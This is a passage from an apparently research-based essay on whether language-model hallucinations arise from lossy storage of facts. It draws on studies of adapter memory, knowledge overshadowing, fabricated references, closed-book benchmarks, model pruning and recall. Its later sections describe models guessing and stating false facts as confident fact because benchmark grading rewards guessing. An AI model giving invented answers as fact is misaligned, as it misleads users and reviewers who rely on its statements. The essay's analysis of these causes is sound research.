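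| Facts added | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Errors rose with the number of facts, and larger adapters could handle more facts. Three other models showed the same rise at rank 16. Every fact in the table was in the training data, so gaps in that data can't explain these errors. In a separate test with unseen names, a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 had error rates close to 90%, as one would expect from guessing.

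The error rate also depended on how the question was worded. With 512 facts, the DeepSeek model was wrong 3.5% of the time on direct questions and 15.2% of the time on paraphrased ones. So the adapter often contained the digits even when the model failed to produce them, and the error rate on one kind of question doesn't measure exactly what the model has stored.

Wang and colleagues use rank as a rough stand-in for memory and warn that it is not the same as the number of bits, B. Other work supports a rough connection between rank and memory. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that an adapter can learn only a limited amount, and that the limit rises with rank. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize*, measured the limit in bits by training adapters on random tokens. After long training, adapters on a small model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable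 parameter.

These measurements make it doubtful that Wang and colleagues' adapters ran out of storage capacity. The digits for 28,672 names contain about 95,000 bits. Even the rank-4 adapter has a few million parameters, so it should have needed only a small fraction of a bit per parameter, but it did barely better than guessing.

The error rates support the same conclusion. After lucky guesses are subtracted, the rank-4 adapter recalled about 1,800 facts whether it was trained on 2,048 or 8,192, as we would expect if its memory were full. But with 28,672 facts it recalled only about 500, and the number for rank 16 fell from about 4,700 to 1,200. A memory of fixed size, used as well as possible, would not hold less because there was more to learn, so some other limit must have set in. Perhaps the facts interfered with one another during training, or ten passes were too few.

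The position of the adapters may have contributed. A transformer has attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. Tan and colleagues compared adapters of almost equal size on a model with half a billion parameters. Those on the MLP layers stored 2.27 bits per parameter, and those on the attention layers stored 0.53. Wang and colleagues placed their adapters on attention layers, as did Guo and Li. This may be one reason Guo and Li's adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per parameter, while their small transformers stored about 2.

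Wang and colleagues also tested facts that follow from one another. When 8,192 questions depended on only 820 independent facts, the error rate was 9.1%, compared with 44.7% when each question had its own random answer. This supports the idea that independent facts take up the memory. But the number of questions must also have had an effect, because 28,672 questions based on 2,868 facts had an error rate of 56.3%, higher than for 8,192 unrelated facts.

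### Small budgets in large models

Capacity measurements by Allen-Zhu and Li and by Morris and colleagues suggest that models with billions of parameters can store a great many facts. The theory can therefore explain their errors only if little of that capacity is available for random facts. Guo and Li give two reasons why this might be so. Many training methods discourage a model from memorizing individual examples, because memorization can make it worse at handling new text. Random facts also compete for memory with grammar, common knowledge and other patterns, which a model learns first because they help predict far more of the training text.

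The competition follows from a simple inequality, where W stands for the parameters, F for the random facts and S for the patterns:

I(W; F) ≤ I(W; F, S) − I(W; S)

If facts and patterns are independent, the information a model has about random facts can't exceed its total information minus what it has about patterns. This limit doesn't establish how large the total is or how much is left for facts, and Guo and Li don't measure either for a commercial model. They cite an experiment with 400,000 invented profiles, in which a model with about 253 million parameters was right only about 40% of the time about people who appeared four times in training. For the people it didn't know, the model wrote fluent but false profiles.

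A model can also store too few bits of a fact when it has plenty of capacity. Tan and colleagues planted 36 random eight-digit numbers in the training data for an adapter with 2.2 million parameters. Each number contained 26.4 bits, so together they contained less than 1,000 bits. The adapter stored 23.8 bits of a number that appeared in 16 training records, but only 4.5 bits of one that appeared in a single record, even though training covered the data three times. Storing only 4.5 bits leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among 4 million equally likely numbers.

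## Which facts language models get wrong, and what they put in their place

Researchers who plant random numbers in the training data can measure exactly what a model has lost. For facts about real people, books and laws, they have to examine the model's errors instead. If limited memory causes many of these errors, the errors should follow a pattern.

Training lowers a model's total log-loss over all the text. Storing a bit of information about a detail can lower the loss each time the detail appears, so a bit about a birthday that appears 1,000 times can reduce the total 1,000 times as much as a bit about one that appears once. A model without enough memory for every fact should therefore get rare facts wrong first, especially random ones. When a detail is missing, the model can still use the wording of the question and the general statistics it has learned. It should then substitute a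 detail of the right type, such as a year for a year, and often a common one.

It is less clear whether a wrong answer should also be close to the truth. If the true year is 1926, log-loss penalizes probability assigned to 1927 as much as probability assigned to 1870. Wrong answers should be close only where the model has kept part of the fact, as with the small model in Ellinger and Groh's tests, whose wrong dates often had the right year.

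### Rare facts and common answers

*Popular but Wrong* (2025) compared three things that might affect a model's accuracy: how popular the subject of a question is, how popular the correct answer is, and how often the two occur together. Co-occurrence correlated most strongly with accuracy, even with the other two held constant. This makes sense, because a famous person's birthplace can still be a rare fact if few texts mention it.

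About 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones, but this is weak evidence that models favor popular answers. About half would be more popular by chance if a model drew its wrong answers from the same pool as the true ones. The evidence that models favor related answers is stronger. Between 20% and 40% of the wrong answers occurred together with the subject more often than the correct answer did. Two names picked at random rarely appear together, so the models must often have chosen something with a real link to the subject. For example, a model might name the city where a person worked instead of the one where the person was born.

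Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, tested directly whether common facts displace rarer ones. They trained models from scratch on artificial pairs of statements that shared most of their wording. They illustrate the effect, which they call overshadowing, with "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". A model that ignores the rarer word, "Groundhog", completes the second phrase with "Year".

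They varied the ratio of common to rare examples from 2:1 to 100:1 and calculated

R = p(common answer | rare prompt) / p(common answer | common prompt)

R is 0 if the model never gives the common answer to the rare prompt, and 1 if it gives that answer equally often to both. If P is the ratio of common to rare examples, the results followed

R = α · log(P / P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of the ratio therefore adds the same amount to the error rate. R rose in the same way as the shared wording became longer relative to the part that differed. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only the word "singer" rules out politicians, and a model answered "Kim Jong Un".

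Zhang and colleagues then used the formulas to predict the errors of models fine-tuned on made-up facts written in ordinary language. The predictions were off by 8.0% on average, or 4 percentage points if the true error rate was 50%.

Compression predicts the results so far, but it does not predict that R would also rise with model size, as it did across models from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. A shortage of memory should hurt small models most, and the larger models could have stored the training set, which had at most about 20 million tokens, many times over. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to larger models' greater tendency to generalize, which makes them treat similar statements as one pattern.

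Their remedy, CoDA, also suggests that lack of space wasn't the main problem. It calculates the model's probabilities with and without the distinguishing word, and favours answers that the word makes more likely. On one set of overshadowing questions, it raised Mistral-7B's share of exact answers from 21.6% to 49.5%. CoDA leaves the parameters unchanged, so the model must already have had the information for many of the answers it was getting wrong.

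In one of their examples, the detail the model missed was in the prompt. They asked GPT-4o how likely it was that a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box would be alive when the box was opened. The model answered 0% when the question was short, but 50% when a longer description surrounded the word "dead". The second answer is the usual one to the famous puzzle, in which the cat starts out alive. The model gave a common answer in place of a rarer one even though it had lost nothing from its training, so this kind of error does not prove that the model stored information lossily.

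### Fabricated references

Zhang and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote a paper called "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". The correct answer was Yi Tay, but the model named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. The substitute was also a researcher in the same field, but a more famous one.

References are a good test of the compression account because some parts are much easier to predict than others. An article's topic suggests words for its title, a likely journal and prominent authors, and the year usually falls within a narrow range. A DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, often ends in characters that can't be predicted from the rest of the reference. This makes it close to a random fact, so a model should lose it before the title.

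*MuninAI* (2026) reports that Rao and Callison-Burch checked each field in references for 931 papers and found that the DOI was consistently the least accurate. This fits the prediction, but DOIs would also do badly simply because they are long and one wrong character makes the whole string wrong. A model that got each of ten characters right 95% of the time would produce a correct string only about 60% of the time.

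Many fabricated references are partly true. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) describes a type that mixes valid details with invented ones. It also cites a comparison of bibliographies written by ChatGPT, in which a substantial share of the references did not exist or had errors such as wrong authors, wrong years or made-up DOIs. A real title with the wrong year is a plausible substitution. This is less clear for a completely invented paper, which has no original to replace but may combine parts of several real ones.

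Audits show how easily readers miss such references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarizes a study of biomedical papers by Topaz and colleagues. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses results from the detection company GPTZero, which scanned most of the papers accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examines three conferences on language processing. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers research on computing education.

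| Papers | Period | Fabricated references |
|---|---|---|
| About 2.5 million biomedical papers | January 2023 to February 2026 | 4,046, in 2,810 papers |
| 4,841 NeurIPS papers | 2025 | 100, in 53 papers |
| All papers at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 2024 and 2025 | At least one in each of nearly 300 papers |
| Computing education papers | 2025 to early 2026 | 30, in 14 papers |

Three to five expert reviewers had read each of the NeurIPS papers. In biomedicine, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Far more researchers were using models to write by then, so the rise doesn't mean that models became less accurate.

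Counts also depend heavily on method. A study by Zhao and colleagues, also summarized in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, estimated about 147,000 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone, in four collections that together are about as large as the biomedical one. Automatically flagged citations still need manual checking. GPTZero flagged 9,000 of 700,000 citations for such checks in submissions to another conference, ICLR 2026. In the computing education audit, manual checks confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references.

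Published references are also a biased sample of what models write. An author is likely to catch a garbled title or an absurd journal name before submitting a paper, so the believable errors survive. The audits are good evidence that models produce plausible substitutions and that experts miss them, but they can't show what share of all the errors models make in references are plausible substitutions.

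### Scores on closed-book tests

AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is a closed-book test, meaning that models must answer its factual questions without searching for the answers. It covers subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. The company selected questions that leading models found difficult, so error rates on the test are higher than those for everyday questions (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

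The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is not the share of answers that are wrong, but

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a fully correct one. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

In the first results, published in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 43 and Gemini 4 Argon 42 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). A revised version of the benchmark then dropped questions that had become too easy, so its results are not comparable with the earlier ones. The next table combines the September figures with results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Figures marked "about" are calculated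 from the published ones.

| Model | Version | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | v1 | 50% | 15% | about 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | v1 | 63% | 51% | about 19% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Newer models show the same pattern. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second for correct answers in November, but Astra's hallucination rate was 59%.

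A memory limit can explain why a model fails to give a correct answer, but these results show that it doesn't determine whether the model then gives a false answer or declines to answer. *KGHaluBench* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison of two small models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable descriptions of 38.8% of the subjects in the test. Llama declined to answer much more often, so it gave false descriptions of 30.0% of the subjects, compared with 58.7% for Gemma.

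Another widely used test, SimpleQA Verified, has 1,000 questions, most of which ask for a date, person, number or place. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, reported a best score of 55.6 out of 100, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a measure that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. In Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, which covers several later models, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. When Epoch AI added an instruction to guess, the average share of questions declined by the models it retested fell from 15% to under 1%. The instruction did not change what the models had stored, so how often a model abstains is weak evidence of how much it has stored.

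Most language models still don't often decline to answer. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of models for Arabic and English, compares them with several others on SimpleQA Verified. It reports that most of the open models and two of the three leading commercial ones guessed on almost every question they couldn't answer correctly. The Jais models mostly declined to answer such questions.

Whether a model abstains also depends on what the question is about. *HalluHard* (2026) compared questions about obscure but real things with questions about invented ones. On art and research, models had trouble with the obscure items but abstained more often on the invented ones. This fits the idea that a partly stored fact is more likely to produce a substitution than one that was not stored at all. But the pattern was less clear in the other subjects, and in older tests by Ivgi and colleagues,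 models readily made up facts about invented people.

It is hard to determine how much size helps commercial models. Artificial Analysis suggested that Grok 4's lead in correct answers in 2025 might be due to its number of parameters and the amount of pretraining compute. That would be consistent with size limiting how many facts a model can store, but companies also use different training data, so comparing their models can't isolate the effect of size.

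### Compressing a trained model

A trained model can itself be compressed to run with fewer computing resources. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, and pruning deletes some parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much knowledge a model lost when they quantized it, but not whether it then gave wrong facts or garbled ones.

In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) looked at the form of the errors that compressed models make. They worked with models made of many small networks, called experts, only a few of which process any given token. They removed a quarter or half of the experts, either by deleting the least important ones or by merging them into others, and then ran the compressed models on five tasks from the web-hosting company Hostinger, with 2,000 examples each.

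The longest task was to write a complete marketing email in HTML, the code that describes a page's layout. These are the results for one model, Qwen3-30B.

| | Original model | Half the experts deleted | Half merged into others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails that passed all format checks | 88.7% | 59.2% | 34.4% |
| Emails too wide for a phone screen | 10.0% | 35.1% | 51.7% |
| Emails that ran to the length limit | 6 | 102 | 215 |
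| Average quality of emails that passed, out of 100 | 79.2 | 76.5 | 73.1 |

Most of the loss in quality came from obvious failures. Some emails repeated the same text until they hit the length limit, and others had code that other software couldn't read. Across both models tested, failed format checks accounted for 90% to 95% of each significant loss of quality on this task. The emails that passed were nearly as good as before, though they may have been the easier ones to write.

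In a shorter writing task, the compressed versions of Qwen3-30B also often began non-English texts with English words from the instructions, as in "This dominio es". With a quarter of the experts merged, this happened in 39.6% of the non-English texts, compared with 3.3% for the original model.

This doesn't match the simple picture in which a fluent decoder hides every loss. The mismatch probably arises because a language model's parameters contain both the stored facts and the decoder. Stronger JPEG compression leaves the program that opens the file intact, but pruning a language model can damage its ability to write well-formed text as well as the facts it stores.

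The other three tasks had short answers. The models had to copy a brand name from a description, choose a category for a product, or report whether a text mentioned colours or fonts. For brands and categories, software restricted the choice of tokens to keep answers in the required format, and at least 99.9% of answers were valid. The third task had no such restriction, and at least 99.7% of its answers were valid. Errors were hard to see because almost every failure was a wrong answer in the correct format. These tasks supplied the relevant information in the prompt, so they provide little evidence about whether pruning removes rare facts first.

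Average scores can hide many of these changes. When Rasymas and Kvedaras deleted a quarter of Qwen3-30B's experts, its score for product categories fell by only one percentage point. But 4.8% of its answers changed from right to warong, 3.8% changed from wrong to right, and only 78% of the categories it gave were the same as before.

Qwen3-30B named a brand in 87.2% of cases before compression and in 95.2% after half its experts were merged. Its score rose because every description in the test contained a brand. About a quarter of Hostinger's real requests contain no brand, and the correct response to those is to say so.

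## Missing facts, failed recall and rewarded guessing

Lossy storage would explain why language models get rare facts wrong and often replace them with common ones. But a model could also make these errors because the fact was never in its training data, because it stored the fact but failed to retrieve it, or because its training rewarded guessing over abstaining. Judging how much compression explains requires comparing it with these alternatives.

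### The argument in steps

The argument from compression to hallucination runs as follows:

1. A model's parameters hold less information than its training text, so training loses many details.
2. When a question calls for a lost detail, the model fills the gap with something that its general knowledge makes likely.
3. It states the result as confidently as a fact it has stored.
4. Therefore, hallucinations are compression errors.

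Capacity measurements support the claim that models store less information than their training data contains. But they measure only the total amount stored, so they can't show that a model has lost any particular fact.

A lost detail is less certain to lead to an invented one, because the model can also give a vaguer answer or abstain. Models can also invent details they never saw. If someone's birthday was never in the training data, the model can still guess a date from the same general knowledge of birthdays.

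"Confidently" can mean that the model states something as plain fact, or that it gives the statement a high probability. DeepSeek-V3 stated all three of its dates for Kalai's birthday as fact, but it probably gave none of them a high probability, since it produced a different date each time. The argument requires only that the model state errors as fact. Guo and Li's memory theorem supports the stronger claim that a model with too little memory gives some false statements the same high score as facts.

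Even if all the premises are true, they show only that lost detail can cause hallucinations, not that it causes all of them.

### The strong version and the narrow one

*Do You Remember?* defends the strong version, in which all hallucination is an artifact of decompression. It proposes the formula

Hallucination ∝ F × (1 − C)

F is the number of outputs that fit what the system has stored, and C is how much information about the original has survived. On this view, storing more or leaving the decoder fewer possible outputs addresses the cause of hallucination, while fact-checking and training on human feedback treat only the symptoms.

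The formula is a hypothesis, and the paper doesn't test it on a language model's facts. It defines C as mutual information, measured in bits, so 1 − C makes sense only if C is first converted to a fraction. The experiments compress pictures of faces, and one of them counts against the theory because severe loss led to visible degradation instead of a believable wrong face. A language model's internal representations had lost the visual detail of the faces, and a decoder produced pure noise from them.

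The paper also predicts more hallucination on rare tokens. That is a weak test, because missing coverage and failed recall lead to the same prediction.

Some hallucinations involve no lost detail. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, counted them correctly by spelling out the word. Models also repeat falsehoods that they have learned accurately. Defining "compression" broadly enough to cover these cases would make the theory unfalsifiable.

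In the narrow version, lossy storage is one of several causes. Guo and Li make the clearest case for it, because their setting rules out missing facts as a cause and lets the model reject any claim.

The lossy storage account and its rivals imply different changes that should reduce false answers. The entries below follow from how each account works, though its defenders haven't stated all of them.

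| Change | Lossy storage | Missing coverage | Failed recall | Rewarded guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Fewer errors on facts it has seen | No help with unseen facts | May not help | No direct effect |
| More repetition in training | Facts stored more fully | Can't supply absent facts | Facts easier to retrieve | No direct effect |
| Reasoning before answering | Little help with random facts | Little help with random facts | Recovers stored answers | No direct effect |
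| Related facts as hints | Help by narrowing the choice | Help by narrowing the choice | Recover stored answers | No direct effect |
| Penalty for wrong answers | Fewer wrong answers, but fewer right ones too | More abstention, if the model can recognize unseen facts | Some stored facts withheld | Far fewer wrong answers, few right ones lost |

### Facts missing from the training data

Kalai and Vempala prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that predicts text well will make some false statements, however much memory it has. They consider arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday and where. If such a statement wasn't in the training data, the model can't use any rule to work out whether it is true.

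The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the documents in a sample state a fact that appears in no other document in the sample, then about 20% of further documents will state a fact that is new. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often statements of each kind occur in real text. A calibrated model therefore has to give about 20% of its probability to facts that are not in its training data. It can't distinguish these facts from the far more numerous false statements of the same kind, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

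With 99% probability, and provided that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true,

hallucination rate ≥ M − δ − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here M is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated, and n is the number of training documents. Suppose half the facts in a million documents appear exactly once and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact. The last two terms add up to less than 0.01, so a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates at least 49% of the time when it generates statements of this kind.

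The proof uses the number of facts that appear once in the training data only to estimate how many others are missing from it. The bound does not imply that models will misstate the facts that appear once, and a model with enough memory could reproduce all of them.

Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to questions and to models that can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, they expect a model that has only been pretrained to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, because a model that systematically gave likely statements too much probability could lower its loss by scaling those probabilities down. Post-training can undo this calibration, as it did for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bound is therefore less informative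 about finished chatbots than about the models they start from.

Missing coverage also doesn't explain some well-known errors, such as fabricated references. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications appear several times in the training data, in reference lists, indexes and authors' own pages, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. They name limited capacity as another possible cause. Fabricated references therefore support the compression account better than invented claims about what someone ate for lunch.

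Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records the models generated rose from about 0 to about 50%. Four older language models, trained further on invented biographies, also hallucinated more when more of the biographies appeared only once.

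This fits the theory but doesn't isolate missing coverage as the cause. The training sets were all the same size, so a set with fewer one-off facts also contained fewer facts overall and repeated each one more often. An explanation based on lossy storage would also predict fewer errors for such a set.

In another test, Miao and Kearns took 5% of the training examples and repeated them ten times near the end of training. Hallucination in one small model, T5-Small, fell by about 40%, while its accuracy on direct prompts stayed roughly the same. They argue that the model became overconfident about the repeated facts and so wrote about them more often. The rate of false statements in free writing thus depends partly on which facts a model tends to bring up. But late repetition made two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, hallucinate more, while early repetition reduced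 their hallucination by 8–10%.

More and better data would reduce missing coverage. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept an earlier proof that every language model must fail on infinitely many possible inputs. But they prove that, with enough good data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of meeting such an input can be made arbitrarily small. This is a good reply to the claim that hallucination is an inherent flaw of language models, but not to the argument from limited memory, because the proof puts no limit on the model's size.

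### Facts stored but not recalled

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a fact is absent from the parameters. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate storage from recall with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test storage, they gave a model the passage that leads up to a fact, typically about 100 words, and had it complete the statement or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four short questions without the passage, two in the order in which Wikipedia states the fact and two in reverse. A model might say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

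GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts without reasoning, and 11–12% with it. Fewer than 5% of responses were partial answers or refusals, so when recall failed, the models nearly always gave a wrong answer, though the prompt did ask for a short answer and nothing else.

Recall failed most often for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. It recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited. A model's errors can therefore concentrate on rare facts even when it has stored most of them, which weakens one of the main arguments for the compression account.

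Model size affected storage more than recall. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the largest, with 27 billion. We would expect this if limited memory restricts what a model can store, though larger models often also train on more text. Recall failures didn't fall in the same way, and peaked at 40% when models answered without reasoning.

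The test of storage is lenient, however. A fact counted as stored if the model was usually right on either storage task, but as known only if it was usually right on all four questions. The passage may also supply part of the answer. Suppose that identifying a musician's birthplace takes 10 bits and the model has kept 6. Without the passage, 16 equally likely towns remain, but a paragraph about the musician's youth might rule out 15 of them. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that were hard to guess from the passage, but a partly stored fact is easier to guess than one the model has lost entirely. Some of what they count as failed recall could therefore be lossy storage.

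The same caution applies to multiple-choice questions. Models did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they could pick from four options. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had stored the link in both directions, but picking one of four options takes only 2 bits of information.

Reasoning provides better evidence, because the model gets no new information from outside. In models built to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and at most 20% of those that weren't stored. To find out why reasoning helps, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think" helped less, so the extra computation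 must have accounted for some of the gain.

One question was when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, the model answered 2019, a plausible substitution for the correct year, 2018. With the repeated filler, it answered correctly. The filler contains nothing about Pennington, so the information that favoured 2018 must already have been in the parameters.

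Related facts helped too. Without reasoning, the model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. It answered correctly when Gekhman and colleagues supplied the nine earlier kings, which it had listed itself in an earlier attempt. Such lists generally recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, even though the researchers had removed statements that gave away the answer.

Reasoning can also introduce errors. When all the facts in the reasoning were correct, 41.4% of the final answers on the first question set were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one fact was false. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. This is still a correlation, since whatever caused the false fact may also have caused the wrong answer.

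Even with its normal reasoning, the model answered only about 28% of the first set correctly. These questions are much harder than those about Wikipedia facts, and failed recall may explain a smaller share of the errors on them. Models could still probably recall more of what they have stored. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't reason their best by default when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve their recall.

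Some failures of recall look like confident knowledge. *HACK* (2025) first checks that a model consistently answers a question correctly, then rewords the prompt without changing its meaning and looks for false answers. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) shows that models can give such answers with high certainty, and that existing remedies do little against them. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording on average, but individual prompts could still mislead a model. These errors are hard for any of the rival accounts to explain, because the fact was in the training data, the model had stored it, and the model wasn't guessing for lack of a likely answer.

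### Guessing that earns points

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that models guess instead of abstaining when they lack the answer because both pretraining and the usual tests reward unwarranted guessing. They argued in 2025 that pretraining leads to errors wherever a model can't tell valid statements from invalid ones, which happens when facts are missing and when the model is badly suited to a task such as counting letters. Post-training should teach the model to admit ignorance in these cases, but developers want high scores on well-known benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

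Under that rule, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only partial credit.

They propose that the instructions state a confidence level t and that graders deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

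p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model should answer only if its confidence is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at t = 0.9.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One abstains on the remaining 40 questions and scores 60 points regardless of the penalty for wrong answers. The other guesses, getting 10 more right and 30 wrong. It scores 70 if there is no penalty, 40 if each wrong answer loses 1 point, and −20 if each loses 3 points.

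The two models have the same amount of knowledge, so no measure of memory could explain why one makes 30 false statements and the other makes none. Real models can differ in the same way, as Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B did. Epoch AI's instruction to guess also changed how often models abstained.

The evidence that grading created the habit of guessing is less direct. A survey of benchmarks shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly it shaped any particular model. DeepSeek-V3 gave dates for Kalai's birthday even when asked to abstain if it didn't know. It may have learned to guess regardless, or been unable to tell that it didn't know. A better test would be to train two copies of a model under different grading rules and count the right and wrong answers each gives.

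Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Their 2025 paper gives the extreme example of a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a table, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it is far less useful than a chatbot.

### How the causes combine

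Most of these accounts are compatible because they concern different steps. To answer from memory, a model needs a fact that was in the training data, survived in the parameters and comes back when someone asks for it. If any of these steps fails, the model can still either abstain or guess. The share of questions it gets wrong for these reasons is

wrong answers = u × a × w

where u is the share of questions whose answers the model can't produce from memory, a is the share of those that it answers anyway, and w is the share of those guesses that are wrong. Missing coverage, lossy storage and failed recall all raise u, while rewarded guessing raises a. For blind guesses, w comes closer to 1 the more possible answers there are.

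If a model can't recall the answers to 40% of questions, guesses on 90% of those, and its guesses are nearly always wrong, it answers about 36% of all questions falsely. Training that cut its guessing rate from 90% to 10% would lower this to about 4% without adding any facts to its memory. Incentives therefore explain why the model guesses when it can't recall an answer, even though lost detail can explain why it can't recall it.

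The calculation assumes that the model can distinguish its guesses from facts it has recalled. By Guo and Li's theorem, a model that makes the best use of too little memory can't always do this. Heavier penalties for wrong answers would then make it withhold right answers too. If the penalties reduced wrong answers and left the number of right ones about the same, the main problem would have been the incentive to guess.

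## Checks that need no original: repetition, consistency and confidence

Chatbot users often have no source to compare its answers with. They can still ask again and see whether the answer changes, look for contradictions with other facts, or measure how confident the model was. All three checks have counterparts in the Xerox case, though some are only loosely parallel.

### Asking again

Rescanning a page exposes only errors that vary between scans, as they did on one of Kriesel's first two machines. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known version of this check for language models. The check targets wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they change with the random numbers used to choose each token. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes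 answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

Comparing answers word by word doesn't work, because a model can phrase the same fact in many ways. The method therefore measures semantic entropy, the spread of the answers' meanings:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. Most of the tests used ten answers.
2. Another language model compares the answers and groups those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question.
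3. A program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculates the entropy of the groups.

SE = −Σ P(c) · ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability of meaning c, and the sum runs over all the groups. If token probabilities are unavailable, the share of answers in each group can replace P(c) and works about as well.

Suppose that a model answers ten times when a bridge opened. Six answers mean 1926, three mean 1928 and one means 1930. The semantic entropy is

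−(0.6 · ln 0.6 + 0.3 · ln 0.3 + 0.1 · ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten different years would score 2.30. If the program did not group answers by meaning, ten differently worded answers would also score 2.30, even if they all meant the same thing. The score applies to the whole question, so if 1926 is correct, a system that refuses to answer when the score is high loses six right answers along with four wrong ones.

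The grouping also needs some judgement. One model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The program treated these as different meanings and flagged the answer, although both were correct.

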